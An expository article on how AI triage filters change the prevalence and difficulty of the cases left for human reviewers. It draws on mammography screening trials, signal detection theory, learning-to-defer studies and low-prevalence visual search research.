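# Prevalence effects and hard-case concentration in human review queues

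## What a filtered review queue is, and how detection is measured

A filtered review queue is the set of cases that software leaves for people after settling the others itself. The software is called the filter, and all the arriving cases together are called the stream. Hospitals, factories and social media companies use these queues because most of the cases they receive are routine and reviewers' time is short. A positive case is one that has what the reviewer is looking for, such as a cancer, a weapon, a defect or a violation of a site's rules. Some filters settle only the cases they score as safely negative, which is called one-sided clearing. Others settle the cases they confidently score as negative or positive and leave people the uncertain cases in between, which is called two-sided routing.

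Breast screening in Córdoba, Spain, is an example of one-sided clearing. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a trial in which a team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. Two radiologists independently read every mammogram, as usual. In parallel, the team ran a second procedure on the same women. Software scored each exam, exams with a low score counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's support. According to the trial's registry entry on CenterWatch, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*, only exams that score above 7 go to radiologists.

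The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The recall rate (the share of women called back for further tests) also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5% by Allegretto's figures in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial could not show that recall was no worse than under ordinary reading. It is hard to know how much the queue contributed to these changes, because the radiologists had both a different mix of cases and the software's help, and the trial did not separate the two.

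Filtering leaves a queue in which a larger share of the cases are positive and a larger share are hard. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran 114,229 past mammograms from a single site through a model that scores cancer risk. At a setting that cleared about three quarters of the exams, the prevalence of cancer (the share of cases that are positive, also called the base rate) rose from 0.76% in the stream to 2.2% in the queue. The cancer-free exams in the queue were also harder. Before any filter existed, radiologists had wrongly recalled 12% of the cancer-free exams that the model later kept, against 7% of those it cleared.

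Reviewers' accuracy can depend on the mix of cases they receive, but plans for filtered review queues often assume it doesn't. This assumption is easiest to see in learning to defer, a family of methods that train a model to decide which cases to hand to a person. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, describe the assumption as common in that field and dispute it. In their study, 226 people sorted images of galaxies, and those whose queue consisted mostly of one type were less accurate on that type than people with a more balanced queue. Mou (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, argues that fatigue and cognitive biases make an expert's reliability drift, and objects to the related assumption that it stays fixed over time.

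Bernstein and colleagues also tried a more cautious setting, which cleared 36% of the exams. Radiologists had caught cancers in 30 of the cleared exams in ordinary practice, so the programme would lose those 30. But radiologists had also missed 129 cancers among the exams that the model kept. If a shorter queue with a higher share of cancers helped them find 30% of those, they would gain about 39, and the programme would find as many cancers as before or slightly more. If they read exactly as before, it would find 30 fewer. The 30% is hypothetical, and Bernstein and colleagues call the true rate unknown.

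### Evidence, cut-offs and four outcomes

A reviewer who starts to flag more cases may have become better at telling positives from negatives, or may just be flagging on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory, a model of decisions under uncertainty, has a separate measure for each.

In the simplest version, which *Beyond detection rate* lays out for research on sustained attention, every case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence, represented as a point on a line. Cancer-free mammograms mostly give little evidence of cancer, though overlapping strands of tissue look like a tumour in some of them. Mammograms with cancer mostly give more, though a faint cancer may give hardly any. Plotting how often each amount occurs in each group produces two overlapping bell-shaped curves, with the negatives on the left and the positives on the right. The hard cases lie in the overlap. The reviewer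 sets a cut-off on the line and calls everything above it positive and everything below it negative.

A positive case above the cut-off is a hit, and one below it is a miss. A negative case above the cut-off is a false alarm, and one below it is a correct rejection. Moving the cut-off to the right reduces false alarms but increases misses, and moving it to the left does the reverse. As long as the curves overlap, no cut-off eliminates both kinds of error.

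Discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. (The standard version of the model takes both curves to be equally wide.) The criterion, c, is the distance from the cut-off to the point midway between the peaks. If c is above zero the reviewer is conservative and wants a lot of evidence before saying "positive"; if it is below zero the reviewer is liberal. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two rates are enough to recover both numbers. The hit rate is the share of positives that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negatives that the reviewer flags:

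d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas can be derived by placing the peak of the negatives at 0, the peak of the positives at d′ and the cut-off at k. The false-alarm rate is the area of the negative curve beyond k, so its z is −k. The positive curve is d′ further to the right, so z(hit rate) is d′ − k. Subtracting the false-alarm z from the hit z gives d′. Adding them and multiplying the sum by −1/2 gives k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two peaks.

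*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from Dutch breast screening. In the study, 21 radiologists scored exams during their normal reading sessions, and the researchers later checked which women had a cancer diagnosis within two years. The counts are for single readings, before any second reader's assessment.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
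| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist flagged the exam | 236 (hits) | 685 (false alarms) |
| Radiologist did not flag it | 79 (misses) | 39,829 (correct rejections) |

The hit rate is 236/315, or 74.9%, and the false-alarm rate is 685/40,514, or 1.7%. Their z values are 0.67 and −2.12, so d′ = 0.67 + 2.12 = 2.79 and c = −½ (0.67 − 2.12), or about 0.73. These readers separate cancers from healthy tissue well, but they are conservative, missing a quarter of the cancers and raising false alarms on fewer than 2% of cancer-free exams.

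The d′ of 2.79 probably overstates the radiologists' ability. They also gave each exam a suspicion score from −100 to 100, and from these scores van der Waal and colleagues calculated an area under the curve of 0.91, which is the chance that a random exam with cancer gets a higher score than a random exam without. Two equally wide curves 2.79 apart would give about 0.98. The gap is most likely due to the cancer curve being wider, since the cancers received scores across the whole scale. When the positive curve is wider, the d′ from the formula rises as the cut-off gets stricter, even if the reviewer's ability has not changed. A small difference in d′ between two queues is therefore weak evidence that reviewers differ in ability if c also differs.

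d′ also needs careful interpretation because it depends on both the reviewer and the set of cases. Removing the negatives that nobody would mistake for positives moves the negative curve closer to the positive one, so the same reviewer gets a lower d′.

### The best cut-off

A conservative standard is not a fault in itself. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* describes a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. Driving on a dry day and cycling in the rain are both mistakes, with different consequences. The same grey sky might be a good reason to drive in a wet month and a poor one in a dry month, when most grey skies bring no rain.

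Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the general rule, and it takes only a few steps to derive. Let p be the prevalence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more often it turns up in positive cases than in negative ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the case at hand is positive are this likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p). Calling the case positive is the better choice when those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging, the reviewer should say "positive" when

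likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The best value of c is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side, divided by d′.

The term (1 − p)/p is the number of negatives for every positive. It grows as the target becomes rarer, which is why a rarer target justifies a stricter standard. In the Dutch readings, there are 129 cancer-free exams for every exam with cancer. If a certain kind of shadow is ten times as common in exams with cancer as in exams without, about 13 out of 14 exams with that shadow are still cancer-free.

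If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the Dutch radiologists should flag an exam only on evidence with a likelihood ratio above 129, which puts the best c at about 1.74. On the equal-width model, this would cut their total errors from 764 to roughly 234, but they would miss around 200 of the 315 cancers. That would be unacceptable in screening, because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. At the cut-off the radiologists use, the likelihood ratio is about 7.6. Since 129 divided by 7.6 is 17, they read as if one missed cancer were as bad as 17 false alarms.

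That figure depends on a model that does not fit perfectly, but the trade-off that van der Waal and colleagues estimated from the suspicion scores is similar. Flagging one percentage point more exams would find 0.29 more cancers per 1,000, or one for every 33 or so extra false alarms. Flagging one point fewer would miss 0.65 more cancers per 1,000, or one for every 14 or so false alarms avoided. Seventeen falls between the two. Other programmes use different recall rates. The Dutch programme recalls about 2.3% of women, while two American studies that van der Waal and colleagues cite put the best rate at 7–9% and at 12–14%. Differences in cancer incidence, the interval between screens and the training of radiologists can all change the trade-off.

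A filter changes p, so it also changes the best cut-off. In the mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues studied, there are 131 cancer-free exams per cancer in the stream and 44 in the queue. If the costs and the curves stayed the same, a reviewer on the queue should flag cases at a likelihood ratio a third as high as before. The assumption that reviewers perform the same on any mix of cases means that both d′ and c stay the same. A programme would like d′ to stay the same, but it should want c to change, at least if the cut-off was right for the stream.

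### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Medical papers usually report sensitivity and specificity instead. Sensitivity is the share of positives that the reader calls positive, which is the same as the hit rate. Specificity is the share of negatives that the reader calls negative, or one minus the false-alarm rate. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that psychologists use the word "sensitivity" for d′, which invites confusion. Calling d′ "discriminability" avoids this.

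A reader who flags every exam has a sensitivity of 100% but no discriminability. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* reports a less extreme case, in which 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Average sensitivity was 84% for the seven who did not read mammograms routinely and 85% for the 21 who did, but specificity was 56% for the occasional readers and 66% for the routine ones. From the pooled counts, d′ is about 1.17 for the occasional readers and 1.44 for the routine readers, who found about the same share of the cancers with a lower false-alarm rate.

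Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really are positive, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that really are negative. Clinicians care about the positive value because it is the chance that a patient with a positive result has the disease, and *Threshold-Free Measures for Assessing the Performance of Medical Screening Tests* ties its importance partly to the low prevalence of disease among people who go for screening. The Dutch readers' positive predictive value is 26% (236 of 921 flagged exams). Unlike sensitivity and specificity, predictive value changes with prevalence even when readers perform the same way. If 2.2% of the exams in the Dutch readers' queue had cancer, and their sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, their positive predictive value would rise to 50%. A manager who saw the value nearly double after a filter was added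 might well conclude, mistakenly, that the reviewers had improved.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from baggage and X-rays

Experiments on how prevalence affects d′ and c are hard to run on working professionals. Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, lists three obstacles. When a radiologist misses a cancer, the patient may leave the clinic without the researcher ever learning of the error. Radiologists are also scarce and busy. The main obstacle is that rare targets require a huge number of trials. North American screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, so an experiment at that rate would need thousands of readings to collect a handful of positives. A radiologist reads thousands of cases over a year, so the experiment could not be completed in an afternoon.

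So Wolfe's group studied the question in the laboratory, where untrained volunteers looked for tools in cluttered, overlapping images made to resemble luggage X-rays. They completed 2,000 trials at 2% prevalence and a few hundred at 50%. Much of what researchers know about the low-prevalence effect, the rise in misses when positive cases are rare, began with such experiments, and later work with the US Department of Homeland Security used baggage X-rays. Laboratory experiments show cause and effect more clearly than hospital records can, because the experimenter knows where every target is and sets the prevalence. But they differ from a filtered queue, where prevalence and difficulty change together and the reviewer may know that a machine picked the cases.

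## How a machine filter changes the base rate and the difficulty of the queue

Three numbers fix the prevalence of a review queue: the prevalence of the stream, the share of positive cases that the filter passes on, and the share of negative cases that it passes on. Call them p, a and b. From a stream of N cases, reviewers receive N × p × a positives and N × (1 − p) × b negatives, so the prevalence of the queue is

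q = pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

This is Bayes' rule, and the evidence is the fact that the filter let the case through. The rule is simpler in odds (the number of positives per negative), because the filter just multiplies the stream's odds by a/b:

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × a/b

Prevalence in the review queue rises when the filter passes on a larger share of the positives than of the negatives, and falls when it passes on a smaller share. The length of the queue does not affect prevalence. A filter that decided a random half of the cases would halve the reviewers' work but leave prevalence unchanged.

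Suppose 100,000 cases arrive and 500 of them are positive, which is one positive for every 199 negatives.

| What the filter does | Positives left | Negatives left | a/b | Queue prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 500 | 99,500 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Clears 95% of negatives and, by mistake, 10% of positives | 450 | 4,975 | 18 | 8.3% |
| Does the same, and also settles 60% of positives as positive | 150 | 4,975 | 6 | 2.9% |
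| Settles 90% of positives as positive and clears nothing | 50 | 99,500 | 0.1 | 0.05% |

One-sided clearing makes positives about 17 times as common here. Two-sided routing also removes positives, so the increase is smaller. If the software settled more than 95% of the positives, rightly or wrongly, positives would become less common than with no filter. The bottom row roughly describes a site whose software deletes blatant violations and leaves everything else to people. Its reviewers would look through about 2,000 cases for each violation, compared with 200 with no filter.

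A filter's overall accuracy doesn't reveal a or b. A filter that cleared all 100,000 cases would be right 99.5% of the time. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a filter with a statistical guarantee can have this problem. Conformal triage uses cases with known outcomes to set thresholds that keep the error rate under a chosen limit. The software then releases a patient, flags the patient as urgent or defers to a human. The limit usually covers all patients together, so all the permitted errors could fall on the positives. With a limit of 10% and a prevalence of p, the guarantee protects only a share 1 − 0.10/p of the positives. Among the lung cancer patients that Li and colleagues studied, 22.8% had the outcome being predicted, so the guarantee protects at least 56% of them. At a prevalence of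 0.5% that minimum is zero, and the filter could clear every positive without breaking its guarantee.

Setting a separate limit for positives solves this, but it requires labelled positives. Under Li and colleagues' formula, a 10% limit needs at least nine labelled positives and a 1% limit needs at least 99. With fewer, the software cannot release anyone. At 0.5% prevalence, finding 99 positives would require establishing the outcomes of about 20,000 cases. When Li and colleagues applied separate limits to their own patients, nearly all the patients went back to human review.

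### Two filters on Norwegian mammograms

Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, ran a commercial AI system on 99,489 past exams from BreastScreen Norway, the national screening programme. The system scores each exam from 1 to 10, and its maker treats scores of 1 to 7 as low risk. Radiologists had already read all the exams, so the researchers could count how many of the cancers found at screening would have fallen on each side of any threshold.

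| Exams left for radiologists | Number of exams | Cancers found at screening | Prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 99,489 | 688 | 0.69% |
| Scores 8–10 | 29,042 | 667 | 2.3% |
| Score 10 only | 10,406 | 617 | 5.9% |
| Scores 8–9 only | 18,636 | 50 | 0.27% |

Clearing exams with scores 1–7 would remove 71% of the reading and miss 21 cancers. The filter passes on 96.9% of the cancers and 28.7% of the other exams. The ratio of these rates, a/b, is about 3.4, which raises the prevalence in the queue from 0.69% to 2.3%.

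If the software also settled the exams with a score of 10, radiologists would be left with scores 8 and 9, where cancers are less than half as common as in the full stream of exams. No programme could recall every woman with a score of 10, since about 94 in 100 of them have no cancer. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, tested a more plausible two-sided filter on exams from ten Norwegian centres. The system has one score for finding normal exams and another for finding suspicious ones. They labelled the 70% of exams with the lowest normal-exam score negative and the 3% with the highest suspicion score positive, and left the rest to radiologists.

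Of the 5,977 cancers found at screening, the software labelled 107 negative and 4,871 positive, leaving 999 in the middle. If no exam got both labels, the middle contains about 275,000 exams and its prevalence is 0.36%, against 0.59% in the stream. If the same radiologists also read the most suspicious 3% of exams, their queue's prevalence would be 1.9%, about five times as high as without those exams. Li and colleagues similarly count urgent flags as human review, because the flagged cases still take up clinicians' time.

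These figures also depend on what counts as a positive. In both studies, doctors later diagnosed cancers in women whose screening had found nothing. These interval cancers are much harder for the software to detect, and it gave a score of 1–7 to 64 of the 195 in Bergan's data. If they count as positives, prevalence is 2.7% in the queue of scores 8–10 and 0.89% in the stream. In Hovda's data, prevalence in the unclassified middle rises to 0.67%, only a little below the stream's 0.77%. Some interval cancers were probably invisible at screening, so the share of exams in which a radiologist had something to find lies between the prevalence with interval cancers and the prevalence without them.

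### Reading prevalence from the scores

If the filter's score is calibrated, a manager can estimate the queue's prevalence before anyone opens a case, instead of waiting months or years for outcomes. A score is calibrated if 3% of all cases that score 3% are positive, and likewise at every other level. The queue's expected prevalence is then the average score of the cases in it. For example, if 100 queued cases score 20% and 900 score 2%, the expected number of positives is 20 + 18 = 38 in 1,000, or 3.8%.

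The shortcut fails if the stream has changed since the calibration. Suppose the positives in the worked example fell from 500 to 250, but the filter's scores for each kind of case kept the same distribution. Then a and b would not change, the queue's prevalence would drop from 8.3% to 4.3%, and scores from the old calibration would overstate it.

Li and colleagues tested a correction that uses a sample of recent cases with known outcomes. It adds the same constant to every score, on the log-odds scale, so that the average score equals the share of positives in the sample. The average is then right for the sample as a whole but may still be wrong within the queue, because one constant can't fix a model that is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. The correction also moves cases across the filter's thresholds. In the lung cancer data, it shortened the queue by releasing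 more patients, some of whom went on to have the outcome, so a programme that monitored only its workload would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

### Why the remaining cases can be harder

The prevalence in the queue depends only on how the filter treats each class, but the difficulty also depends on whether the same cases are hard for both the filter and the reviewer. Engineers faced this problem long before it came up in medical software. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied signal detection theory to automatic monitors that alert a human operator in factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms. *The effects of correlation and response bias in alerted monitor displays* reports a later experiment in which people watched for abnormal states alongside an automatic alarm. The more the person's information overlapped with the alarm's, the worse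 the pair did.

To see how overlap between the software's evidence and the reviewer's affects a queue, suppose that each gets some amount of evidence from every case. For both, the negatives average 0 and the positives average 2, with a standard deviation of 1, so each has a d′ of 2 working alone. Within each class the two amounts have a correlation of 0.5, so a negative that looks suspicious to the software tends to look somewhat suspicious to the reviewer. One case in 100 is positive.

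If the filter clears every case that the software scores at 1 or below, it passes on 84% of the positives and 16% of the negatives, so a/b is 5.3 and the prevalence rises from 1% to 5.1%. The remaining negatives average 1.53 on the software's scale. Because of the correlation, they average half of that, 0.76, on the reviewer's scale, where negatives as a whole average 0. The positives' average on the reviewer's scale rises only from 2 to 2.14, because most of them pass the filter. The gap between the classes therefore shrinks from 2 to 1.38. The remaining cases are also slightly less spread out, with a typical standard deviation of 0.92, so d′ is 1.38/0.92, or about 1.5.

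If the software decides the lowest- and highest-scoring cases itself and passes on only scores from 0 to 2, it passes on 48% of each class, so the prevalence stays at 1%. But the remaining negatives are more suspicious, averaging 0.36 on the reviewer's scale, and the remaining positives are less obvious, averaging 1.64. The reviewer's d′ falls to about 1.4, a change that checking prevalence alone would miss.

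If the two kinds of evidence were independent within each class, the reviewer's d′ would stay at 2 under either filter. The filter would still remove negatives, but which ones it removed would be unrelated to how easy the reviewer found them.

### The best cut-off moves less than prevalence suggests

Because the first filter multiplies the odds by 5.3, the rule from signal detection theory seems to call for a much lower cut-off. That rule takes the reviewer's two curves as fixed, though, and the filter has changed them. For a case that gives the reviewer an amount of evidence h, the odds that it is positive are

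1/99 × e^(2h − 2) × (chance that a positive with evidence h gets through) / (chance that a negative with evidence h gets through)

Here 1/99 is the stream's odds and e^(2h − 2) is the likelihood ratio of the reviewer's own evidence. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best cut-off is the h at which the whole expression equals 1.

| Queue | Prevalence | Best cut-off, equal costs | Best cut-off, a miss 17 times as bad |
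| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 1% | 3.30 | 1.88 |
| Software score above 1, correlation 0.5 | 5.1% | 3.17 | 1.52 |
| Software score above 1, independent evidence | 5.1% | 2.46 | 1.05 |
| Software score from 0 to 2, correlation 0.5 | 1% | 3.98 | 2.12 |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the filter barely moves the reviewer's best cut-off, even though it makes positives five times as common. The cut-off matters only for cases near it, and the filter removes few of those. A negative at 3.17 on the reviewer's scale usually looks suspicious to the filter too, so it has a 75% chance of getting through. A positive at the same point has a 97% chance. The ratio of these chances is 1.3, compared with 5.3 across all cases. The filter removes 84% of the negatives, but mostly ones the reviewer would never have flagged. If the filter's evidence were independent of the reviewer's, it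 would also remove 84% of the suspicious-looking negatives, and the best cut-off would drop to 2.46.

The result changes considerably in the last column, which uses the 17 to 1 ratio that the Dutch radiologists' readings implied. The best cut-off is then much lower, in a region where the filter has cleared more of the negatives. It moves by 0.36, still less than half of the 0.83 it would move with independent evidence. So a programme that put the queue's prevalence into the standard formula would loosen its reviewers' standard too far.

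Two-sided routing, in which software settles the clearest cases at both ends and sends the rest to reviewers, calls for a stricter cut-off for positives even when prevalence is the same in the queue as in the stream. The software would probably have already settled a positive that looks obvious to a reviewer. An obvious-looking case in the queue is therefore more likely to be a false alarm than one that looks the same in the stream.

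### How much real filters and real reviewers overlap

The correlation of 0.5 was an assumption. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) reports that, in a set of mammograms, the correlation between radiologists' assessments and software scores was 0.45 for women with cancer and 0.29 for women without. Bernstein and colleagues published counts of how often radiologists had recalled the exams on each side of the filter's threshold. Fitting bell curves to those counts gives a correlation of about 0.5 for cancers and 0.2 for cancer-free exams.

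With correlations of 0.45 and 0.29 in the model, the filter that passes on scores above 1 lowers the reviewer's d′ to 1.75 instead of 1.5. The best cut-off when both kinds of error count equally is about 2.9, roughly midway between the values for a correlation of 0.5 and for independence. How far the cut-off should move depends mostly on how often the software and the reviewer agree about the most suspicious-looking negatives, which a single correlation over all negatives measures only crudely. The curves in the 2026 theory paper use three mathematical forms of dependence.

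Software and radiologists can disagree for good reasons. In the data of Bernstein and colleagues, the model saw only two-dimensional images, while the radiologists had three-dimensional ones for some exams. The software in Hovda's study labelled 107 cancers negative, including 12 that both radiologists had independently given at least an intermediate level of suspicion. Such errors are serious because a human would have caught them, but they occur because software and radiologists make different mistakes, which is also why combining them is useful. The 2026 theory paper finds that letting software decide the cases it scores lowest and highest can improve on radiologists, even when the software alone is no better than they are.

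The radiologists' old decisions also show how difficult a real queue would be. At the setting that cleared three quarters of the exams, Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists had caught 575 of the 641 cancers the model kept in the queue (90%) and 141 of the 223 it cleared (63%). The cancer-free exams in the queue were harder than average, but the cancers were easier, and the two differences roughly cancel. By the standard formula, d′ is 2.35 for all the exams and 2.45 for the queue, a difference too small to mean much. The queue is harder in the small model because the filter there is more accurate and the negatives confuse both the software and the reviewer. One-sided clearing therefore makes a queue's negatives harder, but not necessarily the queue as a whole.

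Measuring reviewers on the queue alone is misleading because the cancers left in it are easier. If every original reading is kept, the radiologists' sensitivity is 83% on the stream and 90% on the queue, but the programme's sensitivity falls to 67% because the cancers that the model cleared are missed. The programme's specificity rises from 92% to 97%. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) points out that in any simulation with fixed readings, the programme's sensitivity can't rise and its specificity can't fall, because clearing cases can only remove hits and false alarms.

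Under two-sided routing, the cancers left for people seem to be harder. The invasive cancers in Hovda's unclassified middle had a median diameter of 10 mm, against 13 mm for those in the top 3%. Only 32% of them appeared as a spiculated mass, a lump with spikes radiating from it, against 47% in the top group. Plain masses and asymmetries were more common in the middle, and Hovda and colleagues note that these often turn out to be benign. Radiologists had found all of these cancers when they read the whole stream, so the comparison shows which features a reviewer would have to rely on, but not how many cancers they would miss.

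### When the training data decide what people see

Pesenti and colleagues compared the queues that three learning-to-defer methods produce. Selective Prediction defers a case when the classifier's most probable answer has a low probability. Compare Confidence also trains a model of human error, and defers when the classifier's confidence is low relative to what that model predicts for the human. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together, with a single objective. For each method, a threshold set on separate data controls how many cases go to people.

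One of the four datasets, a set of chest X-rays, was already unbalanced. Only 3.2% of its training images showed a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). When the software handled 90% of the cases and deferred 10%, it deferred 38% of the pneumothorax images under Realizable Surrogate, 46% under Compare Confidence and 48% under Selective Prediction. If pneumothorax was as rare in the test images as in training, these images would make up 12–16% of the queue, about four to five times their share of all the images. The software would still decide more than half of the pneumothorax images by itself.

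The other three datasets were images of galaxies, tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. For each, Pesenti's team cut one class's share of the training set, retrained everything and measured that class's share of the deferred cases. The methods again deferred 10% of the cases. The table gives the class's share of the deferred cases when it was common in training and when it was rare.

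| Dataset | Realizable Surrogate | Selective Prediction | Compare Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Galaxies | 51% → 90% | 53% → 91% | 46% → 67% |
| Tweets | 47% → 93% | 47% → 92% | 50% → 90% |
| Photographs | 6% → 30% | 7% → 27% | 7% → 33% |

The team changed the training set but not the stream, so the whole shift comes from the filter. With Realizable Surrogate on the galaxy images, the odds that a deferred image belongs to the class reduced in training rise about eightfold, and so does a/b for that class in the prevalence formula. This happens because a classifier tends to be less sure about classes it has rarely seen, and all three methods defer the cases it is unsure about.

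Compare Confidence shifted much less than the other two methods on galaxies, but about as much on tweets and photographs, so it is hard to recommend as a remedy. The 90:10 mixes that made volunteers less accurate in the team's own user study are also realistic, since two of the methods produced a skew close to that on the same galaxies. Predicting the make-up of such a queue would require knowing which classes were scarce in training, and the stream's prevalence alone would not reveal that.

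## Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Because of this low-prevalence effect, a filter that changes prevalence can also change the share of positives that reviewers catch. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The miss rate rose by about 13 or 14 percentage points for each tenfold drop in prevalence.

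Researchers have since found the effect in many other tasks. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in baggage images, and abnormalities in mammograms and pictures of skin.

### Fewer false alarms in exchange

Volunteers in the 2005 experiment had a false alarm rate of only 0.03%, so it was hard to know whether rarity had made them worse at recognising tools or only stricter about reporting them. In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the search with images that were closer to real luggage X-rays and difficult enough to produce false alarms. At low prevalence, misses rose and false alarms fell. The group concluded that low prevalence had shifted the criterion without changing discriminability.

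*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) describes an easier task that shows the same pattern. Ten people looked for a tool among 3 to 18 separate objects, at their own pace, in 1,400 displays. The table gives their error rates and the d′ and c calculated from them. The last column gives the c that would minimise total errors at each prevalence.

| Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c | Best c, equal costs |
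| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The false-alarm rates come from only about 7, 4 and 6 false alarms in total, so the close match in d′ is partly luck. Still, c rises by a large amount, 0.8, as prevalence falls from 50% to 2%. This is a little less than the 1.0 rise that would be optimal if both errors were equally bad, so the volunteers' adjustment to rarity was reasonable in itself. But Fleck and Mitroff had asked them to treat the task like airport security, where missing a "dangerous" item was unacceptable, and a 31% miss rate is poor by that standard.

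Wolfe's group found the low-prevalence effect in 2005 when they told volunteers about their mistakes, and Fleck and Mitroff found it without giving that feedback. Feedback does matter in other settings, and Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) examine it in a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

### Two thresholds

A single criterion describes the errors well, but it treats the whole image as one piece of evidence. A searcher looks at one object after another and has to decide when to stop. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, proposed that prevalence affects two separate thresholds.

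A searcher first attends to an object, usually one that shares some feature with the target, such as its colour, and then judges whether it is a target. If the evidence passes the item threshold, the searcher answers "present" and the search ends. If it doesn't, the searcher either moves on to another object or gives up. The urge to give up builds as the search continues, and when it reaches the quitting threshold, the searcher answers "absent". When targets are rare, people need more evidence to accept an object as a target, and they also give up sooner.

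Suppose a target is hidden among 18 objects. A searcher who inspects 17 of them and recognises the target 95% of the time when they reach it will find it in 17/18 × 0.95, or 90%, of displays. If the same person stops after 14 objects and sets a stricter threshold for calling an object a target, so that they recognise it only 89% of the time, they will find it in 69% of displays. Stopping early alone would reduce the share to 74%, and the stricter threshold alone would reduce it to 84%.

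The two changes have different side effects:

| | Stricter item threshold | Lower quitting threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misses | Rise | Rise |
| False alarms | Can fall steeply | Fall slightly |
| Time to answer "absent" | Changes little | Gets shorter |
| Typical missed target | Inspected but not recognised | Never inspected |

People who quit a search early raise slightly fewer false alarms because they inspect fewer harmless objects that they could mistake for a target. Inspecting 14 objects instead of 17 removes less than a fifth of the chances for such a mistake. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, false alarms were more than ten times rarer at 2% prevalence than at 50%, so early quitting can't explain the whole drop.

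Wolfe and Van Wert tested the account against a simpler one, in which people make the common response quickly and their haste causes the errors. Under the simpler account, "present" answers should be fast when prevalence is very high. In a simulated baggage search with 98% prevalence, "present" answers got no faster, and the rare "absent" answers became much slower. False alarms rose, as expected with a more liberal criterion. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell smoothly over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time taken to answer "absent" changed with prevalence, while d′ and the time taken to answer "present" did not.

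Some errors may come from guessing after the search ends. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* distinguishes judgements about an object from judgements about a whole trial. A person who has found nothing definite but knows that most displays contain a target may say "present" anyway. Such guesses would add false alarms at high prevalence even if the way the person judges individual objects did not change.

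The account also suggests that the effect should depend on the kind of case. A chest X-ray has many places to look, so both thresholds matter. A reviewer judging a one-line comment has little to search, so mainly the item threshold matters.

### What eye-tracking adds

Response times show that people stop searching sooner, but not what they failed to look at. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) describes measures that separate failures of guidance, in getting the eyes to the target, from failures of decision, in recognising it once they are there. The measures of guidance are whether and how quickly the eyes land on the target, and how many other objects they land on. The measures of decision are how long the person then takes to recognise the target and how often they do so.

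In an eye-tracking study by Peltier and Becker, people at 10% prevalence never looked at the target in 76% of their misses. In the other 24%, they looked at it but did not report it. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) summarises this result and adds that making targets rare led people to look more briefly at harmless objects and longer at targets. That fits a bias towards "not a target", in which people need less evidence to dismiss an object and more to accept it.

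If 76% of misses are targets the person never looked at, then someone who misses 40 targets in 100 never looked at about 30 of them. That person looked at the other 70 and recognised 60, so better recognition could recover about 10 targets at most. Practice seems to help mainly with recognition. Donnelly and colleagues review an early baggage study in which trained volunteers identified targets much better but were no more likely to look at them.

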